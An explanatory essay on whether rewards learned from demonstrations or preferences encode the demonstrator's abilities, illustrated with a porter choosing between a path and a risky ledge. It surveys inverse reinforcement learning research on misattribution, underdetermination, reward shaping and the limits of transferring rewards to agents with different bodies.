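# Whether learned rewards encode the abilities of the agents they were learned from

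## What is a learned reward, and how can an agent's abilities get into it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a game the reward can be the score, but for many tasks nobody can write down the right numbers. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not feel able to state how much weight each factor should get. Researchers therefore often record what a person or a machine did, or ask people which of two pieces of behavior is better. They then search for a reward function, called a learned reward, that accounts for the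 recorded behavior or the answers.

An agent's behavior depends on both what it values and what it can do. A man may climb stairs slowly because he enjoys the view or because he has a bad knee. If the cause is his knee but a program explains his pace by reward alone, the learned reward will favor slow climbing, and a robot trained on it will climb slowly even though its legs work well. The man is the scored agent, the one whose behavior supplied the evidence. The robot is a successor, an agent later trained to maximize the learned reward.

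### A porter, a path and a ledge

A porter earns 10 for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step he takes. He can take a safe path of 6 steps or a ledge of 2 steps, where he falls half the time and loses the box. The ledge is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 on average and the path is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so he takes the path.

Researchers describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. The notation here follows *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a mathematical study of what behavior can reveal about reward.

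- A state, s, is the situation at one moment: the porter stands at the fork with a box in his arms.
- An action, a, is something the agent can choose to do there, such as setting out along the ledge.
- The dynamics, τ(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For this porter, the ledge leads to a fall half the time.
- A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. His policy puts all of it on the path.
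- A reward function, R(s, a, s′), attaches a number to each such move: −1 for a step, and 10 for the delivery.
- The value of a state, V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under its policy. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less; on trips this short the sums can leave it out. At the fork the porter's value is 4.
- The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the agent does by taking that action than by following its policy. Q is the total it can expect if it takes the action and then carries on as usual. For the porter the ledge has an advantage of 3 − 4 = −1.

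If the agent never falls, a delivery still earns 10 and each step still loses 1, but the value of taking the ledge is now 8, and its advantage over a habit of taking the path has risen from −1 to +4. Value and advantage therefore depend on both what the agent wants and what it can do, while the reward function, at least in theory, depends only on what it wants. Much of the hope for learned rewards relies on this difference.

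### The claim that rewards transfer

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem of inferring a reward from observed behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to behavior. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward rather than just copying the behavior because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a successor that has the porter's reward can work out which route suits its own legs, while one that copies his policy will always walk the path.

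Abbeel and Ng called this the presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) explained the expected benefit, which is that a reward function is "amenable to transfer to another agent". They wrote that a change in the noise of the dynamics, which here includes the porter's falls, can make a copied policy useless but does not affect the reward's transferability.

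The claim is close to a truism for the true reward, since that is the reward the successor ought to maximize. A learned reward is an estimate, and the claim holds for it only if the estimate does not encode the scored agent's abilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) raise this doubt in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they ask whether engineers could use a reward learned from one car in one city to train another car in another city.

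Abbeel and Ng's guarantee was weaker than the presupposition they quoted. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of each state, and their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected feature totals nearly match the expert's. Such a policy scores about as well as the expert under any weights, including the unknown true ones. They said that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. The guarantee is enough for a learner with the same dynamics as the expert, but it doesn't cover a later learner with a different body.

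### From the porter's route to a dislike of ledges

To infer a reward from behavior, an observer needs to know the dynamics and have a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces actions. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes she knows the dynamics, as Arora and Doshi note. The simplest behavioral model assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action. A common softer model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × the reward it brings), so better options are more likely and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The observer then works out how probable the behavior she saw would be under each candidate reward.

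Ability enters through the dynamics, and Ng and Russell's basic theorem shows where. Suppose the expert takes action 1 in every state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ for the table under some other action a, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

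The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore means that, from every state, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. The tables P₁ and Pₐ describe what the expert can do. An observer who enters the wrong tables gets the wrong set of rewards, and she can't detect the error from the algebra.

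Suppose an observer watches the porter and thinks the ledge is safe. She values it at 10 − 2 = 8, yet he walks past it every day to collect 4. If she is sure about the pay and the cost of a step, she has to conclude that he dislikes ledges by more than 4. She adds that penalty to the reward and trains a successor that never falls. The penalty makes the ledge look worth less than 4, so the successor keeps to the path and collects 4 instead of 8 on every trip.

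The softer behavioral model gives an exact penalty for the ledge. If the porter wavers a little, with β = 1, he takes the path about 73 percent of the time, because it is better for him by 1. To reproduce that frequency, the observer also needs a gap of 1 between the routes, and she can only get it by giving the ledge a penalty of 5. That penalty is the porter's expected loss from falling, 0.5 × 10, which the observer has wrongly attributed to the ledge itself.

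An observer can also underestimate an agent's ability. Suppose a sure-footed porter takes the ledge, but the observer believes that he falls half the time. She thinks he is choosing 3 over 4, so she must infer that he has a fondness for ledges worth more than 1. If she trains a clumsy successor on that reward, it will take the ledge and lose half its boxes.

### Four parts of ability

The porter lacks reliability, since he can attempt the ledge but cannot count on the result. Every agent had a similar problem in one of Abbeel and Ng's simulations, where each move had a 30 percent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Ability has three other parts, and a limit in any of them could also have kept the porter on the path.

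One limit on an agent's abilities is its body, which might be too broad for a ledge, for example. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that carry an object in pairs while one of the two has a hidden fault, such as a joint that cannot turn past some angle or cannot move fast. Even when the fault is precise, the resulting limits are hard to state, because the same movement of a carried beam may be possible from one posture and impossible from another. In the version with arms on mobile bases, a watching robot has 475 candidate sets of limits to choose from.

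Another is the set of available actions. The porter might be slim and steady, with a locked gate between him and the ledge.

The last is planning. Even if nothing is wrong with the man or the gate, it may never have occurred to him to use the ledge. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) formally models this case as a person with limited resources who acts in the real task but plans with a simpler picture of it. Attention belongs here too. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), methods that assume one level of rationality throughout can fail when demonstrators have limited attention or find some parts of a task harder than others.

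A Markov decision process represents an agent's body, available actions and reliability in its list of actions or its dynamics, but planning belongs to the behavioral model. An observer may therefore get every transition probability right and still mistake an oversight for a preference. An observer who believes that the ledge is safe and open, and that the porter has thought of it, will infer the same penalty of more than 4 in all four cases.

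### Misattribution and underdetermination

An observer makes an error of misattribution when she is wrong about the scored agent's ability, and the difference between the ability she assumes and the agent's actual ability ends up in the reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines a version of this error in which the observer is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the flashier of two packs of peanuts and buys it, though it costs more and holds fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes he saw both packs concludes that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

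They also measured the damage in small simulated grids containing lava. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although staying out of the lava and never reaching the goal would have earned more under the true reward. The person therefore demonstrated a long route that touched lava. The program treated the lava-free course as one the person had considered and rejected, so its inferences about the reward were badly wrong.

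Misattribution does not always do so much harm. When Freedman and colleagues drew the true and assumed options at random, the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, because the error usually left the best policy unchanged. They also proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. The porter fails the first condition, because he would take the safe ledge his observer imagines if he had that option. The largest losses in the experiments came from a type of mismatch in which the best option was on the observer's list but missing from the person's. Skalse and Abate, however, found that even mild errors in the assumed dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

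Underdetermination is a different failure, and it can occur even when the observer is right about the agent's ability. Suppose she knows that the porter falls half the time. Let d be his dislike of ledges, so that the ledge is worth 3 − d to him. He prefers the path whenever 3 − d is less than 4, so any d above −1 fits his choice of the path. He may be mildly fond of ledges, indifferent to them or terrified of them. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring one under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin.

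The porter takes the path for any d above −1, so the choice among those values hardly matters for him, but it does matter for a successor that never falls. The ledge is worth 8 − d to that successor, so it crosses if d is below 4 and stays off if d is above 4. The porter's behavior doesn't show whether d should be above or below 4.

In the porter's case, the true answer, d = 0, is still one of many candidates under underdetermination. Under misattribution it is ruled out, because the observer who believes the ledge is safe accepts nothing below 4. More trips by the same porter will not help either observer, and with the wavering porter, each additional trip makes the mistaken observer surer that the penalty is 5.

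People who see an agent take a detour may suppose that something was in the way, rather than that the agent disliked the direct route. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for machine reasoning about other agents, tests for this with videos in which an agent takes a curved path to its goal while a screen hides the middle of the route. The screen then drops and may reveal an obstacle that explains the detour. Some algorithms also look for what limited the agent. They take the reward as given and infer ability, which reverses the classical inverse reinforcement learning approach of taking ability as given and inferring the reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a reward and look for the constraints that best explain what the agent did. Ye and colleagues tell the watching robot the goal of each demonstration and have it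 infer the partner's limits.

### When people judge instead of demonstrate

The porter showed his observer what to do. In preference learning, a scorer, who may be a person or a program, instead watches behavior and judges it. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr describe their method of learning from scores as changing the expert's role "from a demonstrator to a judge". One advantage is that the method can work without knowledge of the dynamics. Another is that judging is often easier than doing. According to an article in The Gradient, anyone can see whether a simulated figure is running properly, but almost nobody could write the commands that make it run.

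Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent at work in Atari games and simulated locomotion. The scorers, who did not have to be experts, said which clip was better, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. Feedback on about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions was enough to train it. To turn the judgments into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. With R(A) for the total reward over clip A, the probability that a scorer prefers A to B is

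P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The probability that the option with the higher total is preferred depends only on the difference between the two totals, as with the ratings of two chess players. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 4 gives 98 percent. The program adjusts the reward to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the loss function for this.

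Both the scorer's ability and the scored agent's ability can affect the learned reward. The scorer's ability is how well she judges, including whether she notices that the box is cracked and whether she understands the task. The agent's ability determines what behavior she sees, and it may also affect her judgment even if she sees everything correctly. Suppose she compares a clip in which the porter happens to cross the ledge safely, for a total of 8, with a clip of the path, for a total of 4. If she adds up what happened, she prefers the ledge 98 times in 100, and the learned reward doesn't penalize ledges. If she instead asks whether the ledge was a sensible choice for a porter who falls half the time, she prefers the path, and the formula produces a penalty on ledges. In the second case she is judging the action's advantage, but the program records her judgment as reward. *Learning Robust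 Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, because it grades each action by what was best under the original dynamics, which in the porter's case include his falls.

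## Can behavior show whether an agent did not want something or could not do it?

A family that eats out every night may dislike home cooking or be bad at it. Economists faced this problem long before anyone tried to learn rewards for robots. In the 1960s they began to treat households as small factories that turn goods and time into meals, clean clothes and other things people want. They hoped to explain differences in spending by how well each household produces these things, without appealing to taste. But in *The Relevance of the Household Production Function and Its Implications for the Allocation of Time* (1975), Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter showed that the implicit price of a home-cooked meal depends on the household's tastes as well as its technology, except under special conditions, one of which is that nobody enjoys or dislikes the cooking itself.

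An observer who does not know how sure-footed the porter is has the same difficulty, and watching for longer may not resolve it.

### Many explanations for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer an agent's reward from its behavior without assuming something about how the agent plans. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so the agent's policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's foresight, biases and oversights.

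In the easiest case for the observer, she knows the dynamics and the agent's whole policy, so she can already predict what the agent will do in every state. She only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Every possible reward fits an agent's observed policy π, because the agent's planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Whatever policy a successor follows, its loss under at least one of these rewards is at least half the worst loss that any policy could have under any reward.

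Most of these explanations are absurd, and a scientist would normally throw them out by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore tried simplicity, which they measured by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

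- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless. The porter wants nothing and walks the path out of pure habit.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner grabs the highest immediate reward. The porter loves each step of the path for its own sake and never looks ahead.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward. The porter hates every step he takes and always does what he hates most.

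The opposite of the true reward can also explain the porter's behavior. If you reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner reverse it back, you get the same policy from a program of almost the same length. Under this explanation, the porter wants to lose boxes but is very bad at it. A capable successor trained on that reward would throw the boxes off the ledge.

The argument's claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases are messy. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to include details like these. The argument from the mirror image does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the true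 pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that she cannot infer from behavior. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Testing ability separately

The proof assumes that the observer knows the correct dynamics. It therefore applies directly to planning, and does not settle whether she could learn about an agent's body, available actions and reliability in some other way. She often can. For example, if she doubts that the porter can cross the ledge, she can pay him to cross it twenty times without a box and count how often he falls.

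If a man crosses a ledge safely every time, he is able to cross it. If he falls, he may have been unable to cross, or he may not have been trying. A test of ability works only on an agent that wants to pass, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies. But the test needs only a small assumption here, since most people will grant that a man would rather not fall off a ledge.

She can also infer ability from choices if she already knows the reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two medical treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one cures the patient. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments must look equally good to the agent, so the experimenter can solve for how effective it thinks they are.

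The porter's pay can serve the same purpose. If he falls with probability q and neither likes nor dislikes ledges, he is indifferent between the routes when his pay for a delivery is 4/q. He falls half the time, so he takes the ledge when the pay is below 8 and the path when it is higher. An observer who sees him switch at 8 can work out that q is one half.

If she is unsure how he feels about ledges, a switch at 8 also fits a man who falls a quarter of the time and dislikes ledges by 2. She can tell the two men apart by making the path two steps longer. The man who falls a quarter of the time will then switch at 16, and the other will switch at 12.

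These calculations assume that he plans well, which is harder to test. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help. So would reading her procedure if it were written as a program, although the reader would need to know what its variables stand for.

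### Errors about the available options

In practice, observers usually assume something about an agent's ability and hope that it is close enough. Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when an observer has the wrong list of the agent's options. They ran 24 trials for each type of error in their lava grids, where reaching the goal was worth 2. The loss is the true reward a robot gives up by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one, so a negative loss means the error helped.

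| The observer's list | Best option | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Only on the observer's | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only on the observer's | 2.059 |

The errors did almost no harm on average when the person could choose the best option. The last row is far worse than the rest, with a largest single loss of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above it.

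This happens because, in the last row, the person's choice can be the worst item on the observer's list. In one trial, the person had two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava. The robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of the truth.

The porter also belongs in the last row. He can take the path or a risky ledge, but his observer lists his options as the path and a safe ledge. The safe ledge, which he doesn't have, is the best of the three, so the path he takes is the worst option on her list. An observer could easily make this mistake by assuming that someone else's body works like her own, because her list would then include actions he can't take and omit some that he can.

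Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt, since that makes the case in the last row less likely. This has a drawback when the extra options include something better than anything the person can do, as in the fourth row. A long list also makes errors harder to notice. If an observer's list omits something the person can do, she may see him do it and learn that the list is wrong, but nothing he does will show her that the list includes something he can't do.

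### Small errors in the dynamics

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who is almost right about an agent's ability is not guaranteed to be almost right about its reward. If the dynamics the observer assumes differ at all from the real ones, the learned reward may favor different policies from the true reward. The theorem covers any behavioral model, including perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, in which only the average reward of each action matters and not how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes.

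A second porter shows how. We can treat a trip along the ledge as a single move that ends in either a delivery or a fall. The first porter gets 10 for a delivery by that route and 0 for a fall, while the second gets 1,000 and −990. If each falls exactly half the time, the ledge brings both of them 5 on average before the cost of the steps, so both take the path.

Suppose an observer puts the chance of a fall at 49 percent. The two porters behave identically, so she has to give them the same learned reward, and it has to favor the path. For a successor that really does fall 49 percent of the time, the first porter's reward makes the ledge worth 5.1 − 2 = 3.1, so the path is still better. The second porter's reward makes the ledge worth 24.9 − 2 = 22.9, so the successor should take it, but the learned reward favors the path.

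Skalse and Abate also measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the dynamics can't be sure that the error is below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. But under Boltzmann rationality, an observer who has the wrong β, and so misjudges how often the agent picks a worse option, can still recover the correct ranking of policies.

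This result concerns the worst case, and the second porter is unusual. An observer who knows that a fall can't be as bad as −990 can rule him out, and a one-point error would then do little harm. Skalse and Abate leave a fuller study of such restrictions to future work. Their theorem shows that an observer needs some knowledge of which rewards are plausible, even when her estimate of ability is very good.

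### What the agent believes it can do

Even a perfect measure of ability is not enough if the agent is wrong about its own ability. A porter who could cross the ledge safely but thinks he would fall takes the path, just as the clumsy porter does. An observer who tests him and finds that he never falls will wrongly conclude that he dislikes ledges.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), tried to infer such beliefs. They assume that people act almost optimally given what they think their actions will do. Their method first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to infer the beliefs about dynamics that best explain those actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. One known task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behavior. Using several tasks with different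 goals rules out that explanation.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated people in a grid world. A standard method that assumed the people's beliefs were correct failed to learn their rewards, but it succeeded once it was given the inferred beliefs. A third program tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together, without any known tasks. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which Reddy and colleagues link to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

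In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. To help them, it then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there.

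With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions more often, at 84 actions a minute instead of 18. The inferred beliefs were therefore useful, but nobody could check them directly. The program also did not have to infer what the players wanted, since only the simulation tested whether it could recover an unknown reward.

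### Learning the planner from data

People have other shortcomings besides wrong beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn the whole planner from examples. Their simulated demonstrators walked through grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a version that made random mistakes.

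Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the learned reward and measuring the share of the available true reward that the plan collected. The average was 67.0 percent for a neural network built on the assumption that demonstrators are perfect, and 79.7 percent for one built on the assumption that they are Boltzmann rational. A network that first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards averaged 89.5 percent. Another, with no known rewards, averaged 86.4 percent when it started from the assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal. Without that starting assumption the average was 2.6 percent, about what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

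Learning the planner lowered the score because the network only approximated planning. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning algorithm that assumed perfection scored 98.1 percent, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9 percent.

The results for over- and underconfident demonstrators are the most relevant to ability, since these agents misjudged how likely they were to slip. The exact algorithm assumed they judged this correctly and still scored 97.5 and 98.9 percent, so misattribution did almost no damage here. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming a perfect demonstrator can work so well because, if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, a program can find that square and do well by going there. The task was also easier because the program planned for an agent with the same chance of slipping as the demonstrator. But when the overconfident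 demonstrator also made random mistakes, the exact algorithm's score fell to 8.7 percent, while the learned planner scored 79.2 percent.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behavior. The network scored close to the maximum on the same grids with every type of demonstrator. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached toward the goal, without picking anything up. A successor trained on the learned reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

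The network could interpret these gestures because it was trained on many similar ones, each paired with the true reward. In most of the robot experiments, it trained on 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labeled states for each. The method's guarantee also requires new behavior to come from the same source as the training examples. The behavior of a person who has just injured a hand would not meet that condition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalizes the problem of inferring rewards from someone who is still learning how to act well, and that person's behavior probably would not meet it either.

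### Failed attempts

A failed attempt is much more informative than no attempt, because it suggests that the agent wanted something and couldn't do it. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that learns from successes and failures. Its model splits the dynamics into the physics of the world and the probability that a particular agent's action succeeds. The robot separately estimates what a person wants and what the person can do.

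Lee and colleagues used a shopping task in which only the person knew the shopping list. The person could not pick up a corrosive cleaning product, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Half of the yellow cups had a fault that nobody could see, so the person picked a good one half the time, while the robot did so 80 percent of the time. Someone who knows she can't pick up the cleaner has no reason to try, and a robot might conclude that she doesn't want it. The researchers therefore let people signal that they wanted an item but could not pick it up.

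Of 28 participants, half worked with this robot and half with one that inferred goals but had no model of ability. After excluding four people who failed a consistency check, Lee and colleagues found that teams with the first robot earned more in the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002). Participants also trusted it more (p = 0.037). However, the first robot also earned a bonus for teaching people about its own limits, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from understanding the person's limits.

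In the simulations by Ye and colleagues, the watching robot knew the goal but still had to work out whether a faulty robot had skipped a movement because it couldn't make it or because the task didn't require it. Watching the faulty robot's healthy partner helped, since the partner had to compensate for what the faulty robot couldn't do. In the setting with two fixed arms, watching both robots roughly halved the error in the inferred limits, compared with watching only the faulty one.

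The watching robot then took over as the partner in new tasks with obstacles. It succeeded in 92.6 percent of trials at carrying a rod in two dimensions, 85.2 percent with fixed arms and 63.0 percent with arms on mobile bases. A robot that ignored its partner's limits succeeded in 51.9, 0 and 25.9 percent, respectively. The watching robot also had the advantage of knowing how its partner chose actions.

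Small children can learn from other people's failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull a toy dumbbell apart. When the children got the toy, they tended to pull it apart, although they had never seen anyone do so. They did this about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than children who had watched a mechanical device make the same movements.

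Older children can reason about desire and competence together. They intuitively assume that people weigh an action's benefits against its drawbacks, which psychologists call the naive utility calculus. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues tested this with 96 five- and six-year-olds in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015). From two characters' choices, the children could work out which one was less able if they knew what the characters liked, or what the characters liked if they knew what each could do. When the children knew too little to tell, they could set up a situation that would reveal the answer.

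## If the agent's abilities are known exactly, does its reward carry over to another body?

An observer who misjudges how often the porter falls or how he plans can easily learn the wrong reward. But even if she knows that he falls on the ledge exactly half the time, knows how he chooses, and has watched him for as long as she likes, she still may not know enough to write a reward for a successor with a different body.

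If the porter always picks the better route, his choice of the path is consistent with any dislike of ledges above −1, but a successor that never falls should cross the ledge only if the dislike is below 4. She can learn more from a porter who sometimes picks the worse route. With β = 1 he takes the path 73 percent of the time, so the ledge must be worth 1 less to him than the path. If she knows that the path is worth 4 to him, the ledge is worth 3. She adds back the penalty for the two steps and concludes that a trip along the ledge brings him 5 on average.

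Skalse and Abate worked out what remains unknown after that under Boltzmann rationality and a related model, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Under either model, two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or both. Neither change affects how a reward ranks policies for an agent with the porter's dynamics, so any reward that fits is safe for a successor with his body, but it may not be for a successor with a different one.

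### Paying earlier or later

Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds the potential of each state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of each state it leaves. Over time these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

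Suppose both of the porter's routes lead to a door, where he hands over the box and gets his 10. Suppose also that standing at the door with the box has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. The shaped reward then gives him 10 for reaching the door and nothing for handing over the box. A delivery still earns 10 in total, and a fall still earns nothing. For a successor that never falls, the ledge is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the path is worth 10 − 6 = 4, which are the correct values.

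Many programs, however, learn a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. To put the shaped reward in that form, a program has to average over the next state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

This average uses the scored agent's dynamics. The porter reaches the door by the ledge half the time, so the averaged reward gives 5 for setting out along the ledge, minus 2 for the steps, and nothing at the door. It predicts his behavior perfectly. But it also gives 5 to a successor that never falls, so the ledge is worth 3 to the successor instead of 8. The successor therefore takes the path, which is still worth 4. This happens because the reward now includes the porter's falls, even though the observer made no error about him.

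If she sets each state's potential to the porter's value at that state, the averaged reward equals his advantage, which is −1 for the ledge and 0 for the path. His advantage is therefore one of the rewards that fit his behavior.

Even in its full form, shaping is harmless only if the successor has the same discount as the scored agent. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose its discount is 0.9, and someone adds 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. The agent counts the later loss as 90, which cancels the gain. A successor with a discount of 0.95 counts the loss as 95, so the stop looks worse by 5. Larger adjustments increase this error, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

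### Dividing the same average between outcomes

S′-redistribution changes what the possible outcomes of an action pay but keeps their average the same. The name refers to S′, the next state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution under dynamics τ if, for every state and action,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where the probabilities of the next state come from τ.

A trip along the ledge again counts as a single move, worth 5 to the porter on average before step penalties. The reward might be 10 for crossing and 0 for falling, or the reverse. The porter behaves the same way in either case, but successors with other fall rates do not. The table gives the ledge's value to each successor after step penalties. The path is worth 4 to all of them.

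| Successor's chance of falling | Crossing pays 10, falling pays 0 | Crossing pays 0, falling pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | −2 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | −2 | 8 |

An observer would probably dismiss the reward in the last column, because few employers pay porters to fall. But a porter could plausibly get 5 for each attempt, whether or not the box arrives. That reward fits his behavior equally well, and it makes the ledge worth 3 to every successor, however sure-footed. The observer could settle the question by reading the porter's contract. If crossing pays 10, falling must pay 0.

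Observing an agent doesn't determine the reward for outcomes that never happen. An observer who watches a porter with perfect balance learns nothing about how bad a fall would be, because falls contribute nothing to the averages of his behavior. If she then uses the learned reward to train a clumsy successor, that reward could assign any value to falling.

### No guarantee for any other body

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 extends this to any behavioral model in which S′-redistribution leaves behavior unchanged. If the successor's dynamics differ from the scored agent's for even one action in one state, some rewards that fit the behavior have different optimal policies for the successor, so a reward learned from that behavior is not guaranteed to make the successor act optimally. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the scored agent's whole policy, so more demonstrations would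 not help.

Skalse and Abate's proof uses an action whose outcomes have different probabilities for the original agent and the new one. The rewards for those outcomes must have a fixed average under the original agent's probabilities, but they can have any average under the new agent's. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so some set of rewards always gives both averages.

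For example, the porter who gets 1,000 for crossing and −990 for falling behaves exactly like the first porter, but a successor that falls 49 percent of the time should take the ledge if it has his reward and the path if it has the first porter's. This time the observer knows the porter's fall rate exactly, and the problem is that the successor's rate is different.

Skalse and Abate measure the error from 0 to 1 with a STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric, which removes the effects of shaping and redistribution and scales both rewards to the same size before comparing them under given dynamics. A distance of 1 means the two rewards give exactly opposite rankings. By Theorem 53, the rewards that fit any given behavior include pairs whose distance under the successor's dynamics is 1, or as close to 1 as you like, however slightly the dynamics differ.

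To prove this, Skalse and Abate find a reward that averages zero for every action under the scored agent's dynamics but affects the ranking of policies under the successor's. Adding any multiple of it, positive or negative, to the true reward leaves the scored agent's predicted behavior unchanged, but a large enough multiple outweighs the true reward under the successor's dynamics.

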